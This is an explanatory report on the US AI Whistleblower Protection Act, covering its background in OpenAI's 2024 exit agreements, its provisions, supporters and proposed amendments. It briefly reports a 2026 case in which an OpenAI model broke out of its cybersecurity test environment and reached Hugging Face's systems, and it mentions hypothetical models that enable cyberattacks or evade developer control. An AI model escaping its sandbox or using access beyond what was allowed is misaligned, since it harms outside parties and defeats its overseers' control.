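# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: Supporters, Critics and the Industry Response

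## What the bill does and the gap in the law it addresses

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the US Congress that would forbid employers to retaliate against workers for reporting certain dangers, legal violations and security lapses connected with artificial intelligence. Retaliation means firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing someone for a protected report. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the two chambers on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), H.R. 3460, have the same operative wording. The bill sets no safety standards for AI companies and creates no new regulator.

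### The gap in existing law

American employers can generally fire a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Congress has banned retaliation against whistleblowers one industry at a time, often after a disaster. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to the collapse of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act to the 2008 financial crisis. A separate law protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. No single federal law protects whistleblowers across the private sector, and Congress has not passed one specifically for AI companies.

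Most of these laws also protect workers only when they report a legal violation. The Whistleblower Protection Act goes further, protecting disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if no one has broken the law, but it covers only federal employees. State law does little to fill this gap. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) identify California's general whistleblower statute as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable models. That statute covers only reports of legal violations. Most other states have the same limit, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who name New York as the exception.

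Bullock and Arnold, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case. A company trains a record-setting model. A routine internal evaluation finds that, with a little manipulation, the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks capable of crippling infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around and publicly misrepresents the test results. It then fires an employee for confidentially reporting the real results to a government agency. Bullock and Arnold doubt that the employee would have any legal recourse, because it is highly uncertain whether the company broke a law.

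The misrepresentation complicates their example a little, since a false public statement about a product can itself be unlawful. Sayidali and colleagues give a clearer example, based on a real event in 2026. An OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had seen the risk beforehand and told an agency, anything illegal might not have happened yet, and it is unclear whether any existing law would have protected the employee for giving the warning.

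California narrowed the gap in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI transparency law that protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The law sets a high threshold for such risks, which Sayidali and colleagues put at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The bill grew out of a dispute in 2024 over what OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made departing employees sign. The fullest chronology is AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports employees of AI companies and campaigns for stronger protection. (Koch, the third author of the article on Congress, founded it.)

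Daniel Kokotajlo announced his resignation from OpenAI in April 2024 on the online forum LessWrong, after two years on the company's governance and safety teams. He had come to think that OpenAI was putting rapid development ahead of safety. On May 11 he added that he had refused to sign its exit agreement, and that by refusing he gave up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The equity was vested, meaning he had already earned it, and news outlets estimated its value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

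Six days later, the journalist Kelsey Piper published a Vox investigation of the agreements. They contained a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticism of the employer even when it rests on public facts, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids sharing confidential information. The agreement itself was confidential, so people who had signed could not admit that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms risked losing vested equity. OpenAI appears to have used these agreements since 2017, and a LessWrong post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl suggested that more than 500 people may have signed.

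The day after the Vox article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity, and the company repeated the promise in a memo to former staff. OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clauses were mutual. Altman apologised and said he had not known that the papers allowed the company to take equity back. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on those provisions. That summer Anthropic, a rival developer, said it was removing non-disparagement terms from its own severance agreements and would not enforce the old ones.

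None of this changed the law. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI had been free to propose the agreements, and that any other AI company could still propose similar ones. Kokotajlo had signed nothing when he left, but he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, who was and still is a researcher at Google DeepMind. The other six signed anonymously, and four of them worked at OpenAI at the time. The signatories described risks ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control of AI systems and human extinction. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to create anonymous channels for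 reporting concerns, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

The letter also contained the legal argument behind the bill. In a passage that Bullock and Arnold quote, the signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections "insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

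OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's NDAs broke federal whistleblower law, and five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman to ask about changes to the NDAs and how many employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities. Grassley introduced the bill nine months later.

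### Who and what the bill protects

The bill protects a "covered individual", meaning a current or former employee or independent contractor. It defines an employer as anyone in business who pays such a person for work, and the definition covers a company's officers and agents as well as the company itself.

The bill protects workers who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security failure that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. The second is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, whether it threatens national security or people's health or safety.

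The security provision concerns theft. It would cover a poorly guarded store of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, but not a model that behaves dangerously. A worker worried about such a model would rely on the danger provision, which closes the gap described above by applying to private companies the standard that already protects federal employees. How much the danger provision covers in practice is disputed.

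The bill protects workers who report conduct they reasonably believe amounts to a vulnerability or a violation, even if that belief later proves mistaken.

Protection depends on who receives the report as well as what it says. A worker may report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, or any member or committee of Congress. A worker may also report internally to a supervisor, or to anyone else at the company who the worker reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem. The U.S. Senate text presents these as alternatives, so workers do not have to report internally first. The bill also protects people who testify or assist in an official investigation.

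The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists, watchdog groups or the general public. Bullock and Arnold consider this limit sensible, because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to competitors. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was one of the events that inspired the bill. He refused because he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, but the bill would not protect public criticism.

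### How a claim would work

A worker who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The complaint would follow an existing procedure, section 42121(b) of title 49 of the US Code, which Congress wrote for aviation workers who report safety problems. That statute gives the worker 90 days from the retaliation to file.

The bill also sets a standard of proof that favours the worker. The worker has to show that the protected report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment, even a minor one. The employer can then escape liability only by proving, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer a month after she reports a security lapse, and cites missed deadlines. If she shows that the report played any part in the decision, the company has to show convincingly that it would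 have dismissed her for the missed deadlines alone.

If the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker may sue in federal district court, where either side can demand a jury. The worker must sue within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of when they knew or should have known the relevant facts, with a maximum of ten years. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page, misleadingly summarises these limits as up to ten years to bring a claim. They apply only to the court action, and a worker must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, so the 90-day deadline for that complaint is the one most likely to defeat a claim. The bill applies the aviation statute's burdens of proof to the Labor Department complaint but does not specify which burdens a court should use.

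A worker who wins gets their job back with the seniority they would have had, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include lawyers' fees, expert witness fees and other litigation costs. The Labor Department or the court may add any other appropriate remedy. The bill offers no reward for the information a worker reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission does pay for tips, and has awarded more than $2.2 billion since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold.

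Under the last provision, no agreement, company policy or condition of employment can waive the rights the bill creates. That includes any clause requiring a worker to go first to arbitration, a private process that replaces the courts and usually keeps a dispute out of public view. An NDA could not remove the bill's protection for a report to an agency or to Congress, but it could still restrict what a worker tells a newspaper or a competitor. AIWI's description of the provision as making restrictive NDAs unenforceable is therefore only partly accurate.

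### The path through Congress

Grassley introduced the Senate bill with five cosponsors: the Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, and the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the House bill on the same day with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) says that restrictive severance agreements and NDAs deter AI workers from going to the federal government, and lists six organisations that endorsed the bill.

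The bill then stalled. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the House sent its version to the Committee on Education and Workforce. Grassley chaired a different committee, Judiciary. By June 2026, according to Legisletter, the Senate had taken no further action. The bill had gained one more cosponsor, a Democrat from Michigan, and only one of the Senate committee's 23 members had cosponsored it.

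That month Grassley and Coons also turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense policy bill that Congress passes every year. Members often attach measures to it that would struggle to get a vote alone. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists Senate amendment 6115, by Grassley and Coons, to the bill, S. 4784. This is probably the whistleblower measure, although the list doesn't include subjects and the same two senators filed a second amendment, number 6444, that day. The Senate ordered both "to lie on the table", which means that senators may call them up later. Senators filed more than 500 amendments to the bill that day, and most such amendments never reach a vote.

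Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to the bill. They credit it with two improvements, protecting contractors and providing meaningful remedies against retaliation, but the bill as introduced already covered independent contractors and provided for reinstatement, double back pay and damages. They also mention a third proposal, the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower provisions.

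Negotiations over the defense bill continued into the autumn. On October 6 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO) later described the bill as almost done. As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment. The original whistleblower bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

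## Who supports the bill, and what they want strengthened

Whistleblower organisations, AI safety groups, consumer advocates and labor groups have endorsed the bill, mostly in two documents from 2025. Senator Chris Coons's office named six supporters when it announced the bill. Twenty-two groups wrote on June 10 to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, urging him to prioritise it. Senator Chuck Grassley's office publicised the letter and its signatories. They included all of the original six supporters except the Center for AI Policy, so the two lists together contain 23 organisations.

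| Kind of group | Endorsers |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower support | Government Accountability Project, National Whistleblower Center, Psst.org, The Anti-Fraud Coalition, The Signals Network |
| AI safety and AI policy | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Policy, Encode AI, Secure AI Project |
| Consumer and technology policy | Center for Democracy & Technology, Center for Humane Technology, Demand Progress, National Consumers League, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
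| Youth and family | Center for Youth and AI, Design It For Us Coalition, National Decency Coalition, NoSo November, Young People's Alliance |
| Labor | CoFund, National Employment Law Project, Working Partnerships USA |

Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that gives legal help to whistleblowers, is on neither list and appears to have made no public statement on the bill.

Some of the bill's most active backers are lawyers who bring whistleblower cases. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represented anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, published a campaign page titled *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*. Much of its text also appears on the website of the National Whistleblower Center. Stephen Kohn, a partner at the firm, co-founded the center and chairs its board. Sophie Luskin, an analyst at the firm, wrote another article explaining the bill's benefits, which Whistleblower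 Network News reported on. Two lawyers at a second whistleblower firm, Katz Banks Kumin, argued for the bill in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

These firms know the field well, but they also stand to gain from the bill, because an employer that lost a case would have to pay the worker's legal fees. They would probably gain less than they can from cases before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where lawyers can share in a whistleblower's award.

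### Former employees of AI companies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, is the bill's best-known advocate among former lab employees. He spoke at the National Whistleblower Center's 2025 celebration of National Whistleblower Day in a Senate meeting room. In remarks published by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, he said that besides the money they might lose, he and his wife had worried about whether they could face legal trouble. He said a law stating that workers may report what they see would help, regardless of how the courts later applied it.

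He also asked for an option between silence and resignation, in which you could "keep your job and quietly talk to relevant regulators". The bill comes close to offering this, since it protects current employees who report confidentially to agencies.

Two other former lab employees, Jacob Hilton and Todor Markov, joined Kokotajlo in signing Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter that also supports the bill. Supporters also often cite the Right to Warn letter. It is evidence of the problem the bill addresses, but its 13 signatories wrote it 11 months before Grassley introduced the bill, so it doesn't show that all of them favour the bill.

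### The arguments for the bill

Supporters mainly argue that insiders see risks first. The June letter cites engineers and former staff who gave early warnings, often about conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". Bullock and Arnold say insiders might be especially important in AI because the only people able to identify a model's risks are often those who helped build it. Governments could also learn about risks from safety tests before release, outside audits and incident reports. But Bullock and Arnold noted in 2025 that the United States had mostly not made these compulsory, and they expected whistleblowers to remain useful even if it did.

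Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto supports the argument with figures from fraud cases. The firm says whistleblower tips led to about 70% of the money the US government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. The figures show how much insiders can know, but they are a poor guide to what this bill would achieve, because the law behind most of those cases pays successful whistleblowers a share of the recovery.

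Supporters also point out that Congress has passed similar protections before, for nuclear workers in 1978 and airline workers in 2000. An article in the National Law Review says that recent whistleblower laws passed unanimously or without controversy. It recommends the Taxpayer First Act, which protects people who report tax violations, as a model for AI. Like the bill, that law gives workers access to federal court and a jury.

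The bill is less ordinary than its precedents make it look, because nuclear plants and airlines already had federal safety regulators when Congress protected their workers. A reactor operator could report a breach of a detailed rule to an agency with inspectors. The bill would not create such rules or inspectors for AI.

Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, lawyers at Katz Banks Kumin, compare the bill with California's SB 53. They object that SB 53 covers only the largest developers and does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover compensation for financial loss or emotional distress. The bill applies to many more employers and lists what a worker who wins a claim would receive.

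### What it would cost employers

Bullock and Arnold add that the bill would burden companies very little. Companies would comply by not retaliating against people who make lawful reports. They would not have to run tests, file reports or delay products. Bullock and Arnold think such a rule is highly unlikely to hinder innovation significantly.

They are right about the duties, but they leave out the cost of defending claims. Suppose a worker reports a danger, and the company investigates, then closes her whole department two months later to save money. The company has not retaliated, but if she files a claim, it may have to justify her dismissal first to the Labor Department and then to a jury, under a standard of proof that favours her. Even if the company wins, it will pay nearly all of its own legal costs, because the U.S. Senate text provides for fees only when the worker wins.

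Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, told clients in June 2025 to expect complaints about allegedly biased algorithms, inadequate safeguards and "other subjective concerns". It advised them to preserve emails and Slack messages about AI concerns, train managers and review their NDA templates. It also suggested that industry groups might want to comment on the bill's scope, which could include every employer that uses AI tools as well as the companies that develop them.

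Fisher Phillips sells this kind of advice, and it recommended that employers take most of these steps whether or not the bill passed. Many large employers already take similar steps to comply with other retaliation laws. Neither the firm nor Bullock and Arnold estimated the cost. A few extra lawsuits would hardly matter to a leading AI developer, but even one could be expensive for a small company that uses AI to screen job applicants. The argument that the bill imposes little burden is therefore weakest for the employers least likely to cause the dangers that prompted it.

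### NDAs that deter people before they speak

The most detailed proposals for strengthening the bill come from Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), who published *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* in July on behalf of AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research group and think tank. They want Congress to pass the bill, "ideally in a strengthened form", so their support does not depend on the changes. Their amendments cover what workers may report and to whom, who is protected, what deters people from reporting, and the consequences for companies that retaliate. Three of the four authors also wrote the August article on Congress by Sayidali and colleagues, which proposes a shorter list of changes.

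The August article begins with NDAs. The bill would stop a company from using an NDA to defeat a whistleblower's rights, but this helps only workers who have already reported or who know the law well enough to rely on it. A worker who reads a broad NDA and believes it may keep quiet. OpenAI's old agreements show how this could happen. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, whistleblowers told the SEC that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.

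Gitau and colleagues would make it illegal to impose or maintain any agreement that workers could reasonably understand as forbidding a protected report. Their model is SEC Rule 21F-17. Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep* explains that the rule bars anyone from impeding a person's contact with the SEC about a possible securities violation, and that the agency has used it against the wording of standard separation agreements. The SEC does not have to show that the wording silenced anyone. Sayidali and colleagues report a record number of cases in fiscal 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

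They also cite *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They say GAO found that sweeping NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. But GAO interviewed only six organisations with experience of whistleblowing, at least four of which said that unclear or overly restrictive NDAs can discourage disclosure. It did not survey workers or measure how many had stayed silent. One of the six, the Government Accountability Project, has endorsed the bill. The explanation is still plausible, because a worker may need a lawyer to find out whether an NDA is enforceable, and some of the organisations said that legal costs are a deterrent.

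A rule like this also depends on an agency willing to enforce it. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes SEC enforcement in fiscal 2025 as the lowest in ten years, with 27% fewer cases than the year before. The SEC whistleblower office's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) mentions no cases under Rule 21F-17, although it deals mainly with awards.

To enforce a ban on NDAs that deter whistleblowing, the Labor Department would need to change its approach. GAO reports that the department's whistleblower investigators act against restrictive NDAs only when an employer uses them to retaliate. The ban would have little force without the fines that Gitau and colleagues also propose, because a worker who stays silent has lost no pay and so would have little to claim under the bill's existing remedies.

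### Outside evaluators and unpaid testers

AI companies rely partly on outsiders to test their models, but the bill covers only people who have worked for the company for pay. This excludes staff at evaluation organisations that test models under unpaid partnerships with developers, as well as academics and volunteers who look for dangerous behaviour without pay. These testers might discover that a developer had misreported its test results, and the developer could respond by cutting off their access to the model.

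Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system or related safety information under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the person's work under a written contract, whether or not it pays them.

They cite the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report shareholder fraud. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the worker was employed by a company's subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers employees of contractors. Another federal law already protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors.

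These precedents concern people who could lose a job. An unpaid tester would get nothing from double back pay and would have to rely on compensatory damages or on the bill's catch-all power to order other remedies, which might include restored access. The proposed definition would also exclude researchers who test publicly available products without an agreement, although the August article counts independent researchers among those at risk.

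### Equity

Much of the pay at leading AI companies comes as equity, a share in the company's value that employees earn over several years and can sell only at certain times. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The bill provides for double back pay but doesn't say whether equity counts. Gitau and colleagues think it probably allows workers to recover vested equity and might cover unvested equity too, but they warn that courts have often treated such losses as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California court held that stock options are not wages.

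Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, half in cash and half in equity, and also holds vested equity worth $2 million. Her company fires her for a protected report and cancels the equity. She wins her case a year later. Leaving out interest and legal fees, she has lost:

- $278,500 in cash pay
- $278,500 in equity she would have earned that year
- $2 million in vested equity

Her total loss is $2,557,000. If a court counts only cash as back pay, doubling it gives her $557,000, or about 22% of what she lost. She could ask for the rest as compensatory damages or another remedy, but she might not get it. If the court also counts all the equity as back pay, doubling gives her about $5.1 million.

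Gitau and colleagues would explicitly include equity in the back pay clause. The August article suggests adding a sentence that defines taking back equity as a form of retaliation. Either change would give the engineer a clearer claim, but only Gitau and colleagues' July wording would plainly entitle her to double the equity she lost. Both would also address the threat Kokotajlo faced, which was to his equity, not his job.

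### Visas and the timing of dismissals

Many AI researchers work in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, most often the H-1B, so losing their job can mean losing the right to stay. Under the bill as written, a whistleblower might have to leave the country before winning their case. Gitau and colleagues would treat an employer's withdrawal or non-renewal of a visa petition as retaliation if it followed from a protected report. They would also give a worker with a credible case work authorisation and protection from deportation for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending.

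Their precedent is the POWER Act, which was only a proposal. The change would place little burden on employers, but it would bring immigration policy into a bill that needs conservative Republican votes.

Under another amendment, the law would presume retaliation if an employer acted against a worker within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer could show otherwise. California adopted this rule in SB 497. Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which it might have mattered. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

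The presumption would add less than it seems to, because under the bill a worker already need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and close timing is often good evidence of that. It would help most when a worker had little evidence besides the timing. Employers could object that a worker who expected to be fired might file a report to gain protection.

Neither AIWI document proposes extending the 90-day deadline for filing a complaint with the Labor Department. Gitau and colleagues list the much longer time limits for going to court among the bill's strengths.

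### Fines and criminal penalties

The amendment with the largest financial effect would let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. Individuals could face fines of up to $10,000. Gitau and colleagues argue that ordinary awards are too small to deter a large AI company. They compare a $600,000 payout with a company's $6 billion in annual stock compensation, which is 10,000 times as large.

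Under the proposed maximum fine, a company with $5 billion in revenue could pay $50 million for a single violation, about 90 times the engineer's cash-only award and almost ten times her award with all her equity included. Gitau and colleagues cite state precedents for other amendments, but none for a fine based on worldwide revenue.

They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime. Managers who took part could face up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. They base the offence on laws in Oklahoma and California, and expect it to work mainly as a deterrent, with few prosecutions. But the bill is mainly meant to protect workers who report danger, so the five-year maximum could apply to many of the cases it covers.

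Another amendment would let workers keep their jobs while their cases continue. This change is smaller than it appears, because the aviation procedure the bill uses already lets the Labor Department order reinstatement before a case ends.

The fines and prison terms would increase employers' legal exposure the most and are the changes most likely to reduce support for the bill. They would also weaken one of the best arguments for the bill, that it requires almost nothing of companies. Counting equity would make losing a case more expensive, but only for a company that had retaliated. The NDA rule would mostly require companies to rewrite their contracts, which OpenAI and Anthropic have already begun to do.

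In their August article, Sayidali and colleagues ask Congress for only three changes: the NDA rule, protection for outside testers and explicit coverage of equity. They call these changes "modest" and do not mention the fines or prison terms. Of the three, protecting outside testers would probably affect companies' daily work most, because a developer that withdrew a tester's access after a critical report might have to defend that decision in court.

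## Which disclosures are protected, and the trade secrets question

These remedies would help only workers whose reports fell within the bill's definitions of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". Suppose an engineer at a leading AI developer discovers that hundreds of contractors can open the storage account holding the weights of the company's best model. She tells her supervisor, and the company fires her. She has almost certainly reported an AI security vulnerability, so the bill would protect her. With small changes to the facts, her protection would be less certain.

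### What counts as a security vulnerability

The definition covers "any failure or lapse in security" that "could potentially" let someone acquire the technology. The U.S. Senate text doesn't require the lapse to be serious, so a shared password or a lost laptop might count. An engineer who reported such a lapse would not have to show that anyone had taken the weights or was likely to.

The bill covers acquisition "by theft or other means" without limiting the other means. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) paraphrases this as "other illicit means", and Fisher Phillips writes of "unauthorized acquisition". Neither qualification is in the bill. Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, *The Future of AI Regulation*, is closer to the bill's wording, with "stolen or otherwise acquired". The difference would matter if a company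 sent its model weights to the wrong customer. The customer would have done nothing illicit, but the bill would still cover the mistake. It probably would not cover a deliberate decision to publish a model's weights, because that isn't a failure or lapse in security.

The definition is much narrower about what the lapse exposes, covering only "emerging" AI technology. The bill defines this as a system whose performance, complexity or autonomy is at least comparable to what people generally consider state-of-the-art at the time. If the engineer had found the weights of a three-year-old model in the storage account, the company could argue the model was too outdated to qualify. She would probably lose unless she reasonably believed that the old model was still comparable to the best or that the same lapse exposed newer ones.

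The bill doesn't specify who decides what is state-of-the-art, or whether a system has to rank among the best in the whole field. A small company's tumour-detection software might be the best of its kind and still be far less capable than a general chatbot. It is also unclear whether the definition covers training methods. Bullock and Arnold read it as covering lapses that expose "algorithmic secrets" as well as weights. But the thing at risk has to be a system that performs at the required level, and a document describing a new training method is not a system.

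No named critic appears to have called the bill's security definition too broad or too narrow, so both descriptions are interpretations of the text. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labor law blog OnLabor, praises both of the bill's definitions as very broad. Fisher Phillips's warning about subjective concerns is the closest to a complaint, but its examples concern the definition of an AI violation. Gitau and colleagues propose changes to most of the bill but none to the security definition.

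The word "vulnerability" is misleading because people who test AI models often use it for a flaw in how a model behaves, such as a prompt that gets around its safeguards. Under the bill, such a flaw can only be part of an AI violation. The same is true of the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems. It escaped through a software vulnerability, but the danger was what it could do once out. If the lapse had also let someone copy the model's weights, a warning about it might have met both definitions.

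### Dangers and the company's response

In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical case, an engineer's safety tests show that her company's best model can carry out crippling cyberattacks, and the company releases it with weak safeguards. She sends the test results to a member of Congress, and the company fires her. The flaw would not let anyone steal the model, so the Act would protect her only if she had reported an AI violation.

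The bill protects disclosures about any breach of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI. The words "committed during" could include offences that have little to do with the technology, such as failing to pay overtime to staff who label training data. If the engineer doesn't know of any law that her company has broken, she would rely on the danger provision, which covers a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger.

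Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about the company's response, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act has no such condition, and courts have had three decades to interpret its danger standard. Under the bill, they argue, a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and they expect courts to take years to do so. Meanwhile, an employer could cite any response, however cosmetic, to argue that the worker had no protection. The engineer's company, for example, could cite the safeguards she distrusts.

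The engineer would have to prove less than this objection implies. The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so a whistleblower does not have to prove the violation, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* points out. The center describes the test as one of good faith, which slightly understates the requirement, because a sincere belief can still be unreasonable. The engineer would need a reasonable belief that the model was dangerous and that the safeguards were inadequate. She ran the tests herself, so she could probably show that her belief was reasonable even if an expert later testified that the safeguards worked.

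The reasonable-belief standard helps much less with an early warning. If the engineer tells her supervisor about the results on the day she gets them, the company has had no time to respond, so she has little basis for believing that it has responded badly. If it fired her that afternoon, it could argue that she had reported a danger but no failure. The wording therefore offers the least protection for prompt internal reports, which give a company the best chance to fix the problem.

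The phrase may have a benefit, though Gitau and colleagues see no clear one. Leading developers test their models to find dangerous capabilities. Without the phrase, the bill might protect an employee who sent an agency confidential results that the company was already handling well. Congress could apply the condition only to reports made to the government, which would solve most of the timing problem.

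In their August article, Sayidali and colleagues say the bill protects employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, but they don't mention the condition about the company's response.

Poppy Alexander, a whistleblower lawyer, thinks the danger provision goes further than earlier state bills. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025), Alexander supports protecting whistleblowers but objects to relying on them instead of regulating the technology. Regulation would make the disputed phrase easier to apply, because a court could compare a company's response with what the rules required.

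### How serious the danger must be

Bullock and Arnold expect the words "substantial and specific" to exclude warnings about highly speculative future harms. An engineer who warned that AI might one day escape human control would probably not be protected, but one who reported alarming test results from a particular model probably would be. This limit could exclude some of the broader concerns in the Right to Warn letter, such as human extinction.

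Sayidali and colleagues say, however, that courts have not interpreted the federal standard as requiring the danger to be catastrophic. Illinois already uses a similar standard for all employees in the state, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from LawAI, where Bullock and Arnold work. Illinois and New York are exceptions among the states.

California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. As Gantt explains, it protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They may report violations of SB 53 or dangers that result from a "catastrophic risk". For a risk to count as catastrophic, the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and it must come about in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level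 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model evading its developer's control.

In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, the cyberattacks cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, less than a tenth of SB 53's financial threshold. Unless the attacks also threatened more than 50 people, the engineer's report would not concern a catastrophic risk under that law. She would have a much better claim under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

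The list of causes excludes other serious dangers. LawAI gives the example of a model that provides terrorists with extremely effective guidance on building and using conventional explosives. It was discussing an earlier draft of SB 53, which had a threshold of 100 people, but the final law's list also omits conventional explosives. Gantt describes an employee who reports that a model causes users to become emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. Gantt considers this "certainly" a substantial and specific danger to public health. A company would probably dispute that, and might also argue that it had responded appropriately, but the employee would have an arguable case.

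The Great American AI Act would not fill this gap. Its whistleblower section would protect workers who lawfully report a violation of "federal AI law", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls Grassley's bill the "gold standard" and sees a serious defect in the draft Act because it doesn't protect workers who report dangers that break no law. California already protects workers who report legal violations, so Bullock thinks the draft Act's protection would add little. Trahan's office has indicated it may be willing to change the section.

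### State laws and broken promises

The bill protects a report about a breach of state law only if the worker reasonably believes that it also involves a breach of federal law or a failure to deal with a substantial danger. Gitau and colleagues expect this omission to cause more trouble as states such as California, New York, Colorado and Illinois regulate AI faster than Congress does. They would add state laws related to AI to the bill, and add state regulators and attorneys general to the officials who may receive reports. As precedent, they again cite the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers violations of "any law, rule, or regulation".

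The bill may already protect disclosures to state agencies, because it refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without limiting this to federal ones. In September 2026 New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). An engineer who used the portal to report a dangerous model that her company had ignored could probably claim the bill's protection, but probably not if she reported only that the company had failed to file a document required by New York law. The bill's omission of state-law violations matters less in California, where the general whistleblower statute covers breaches of federal, state and local law.

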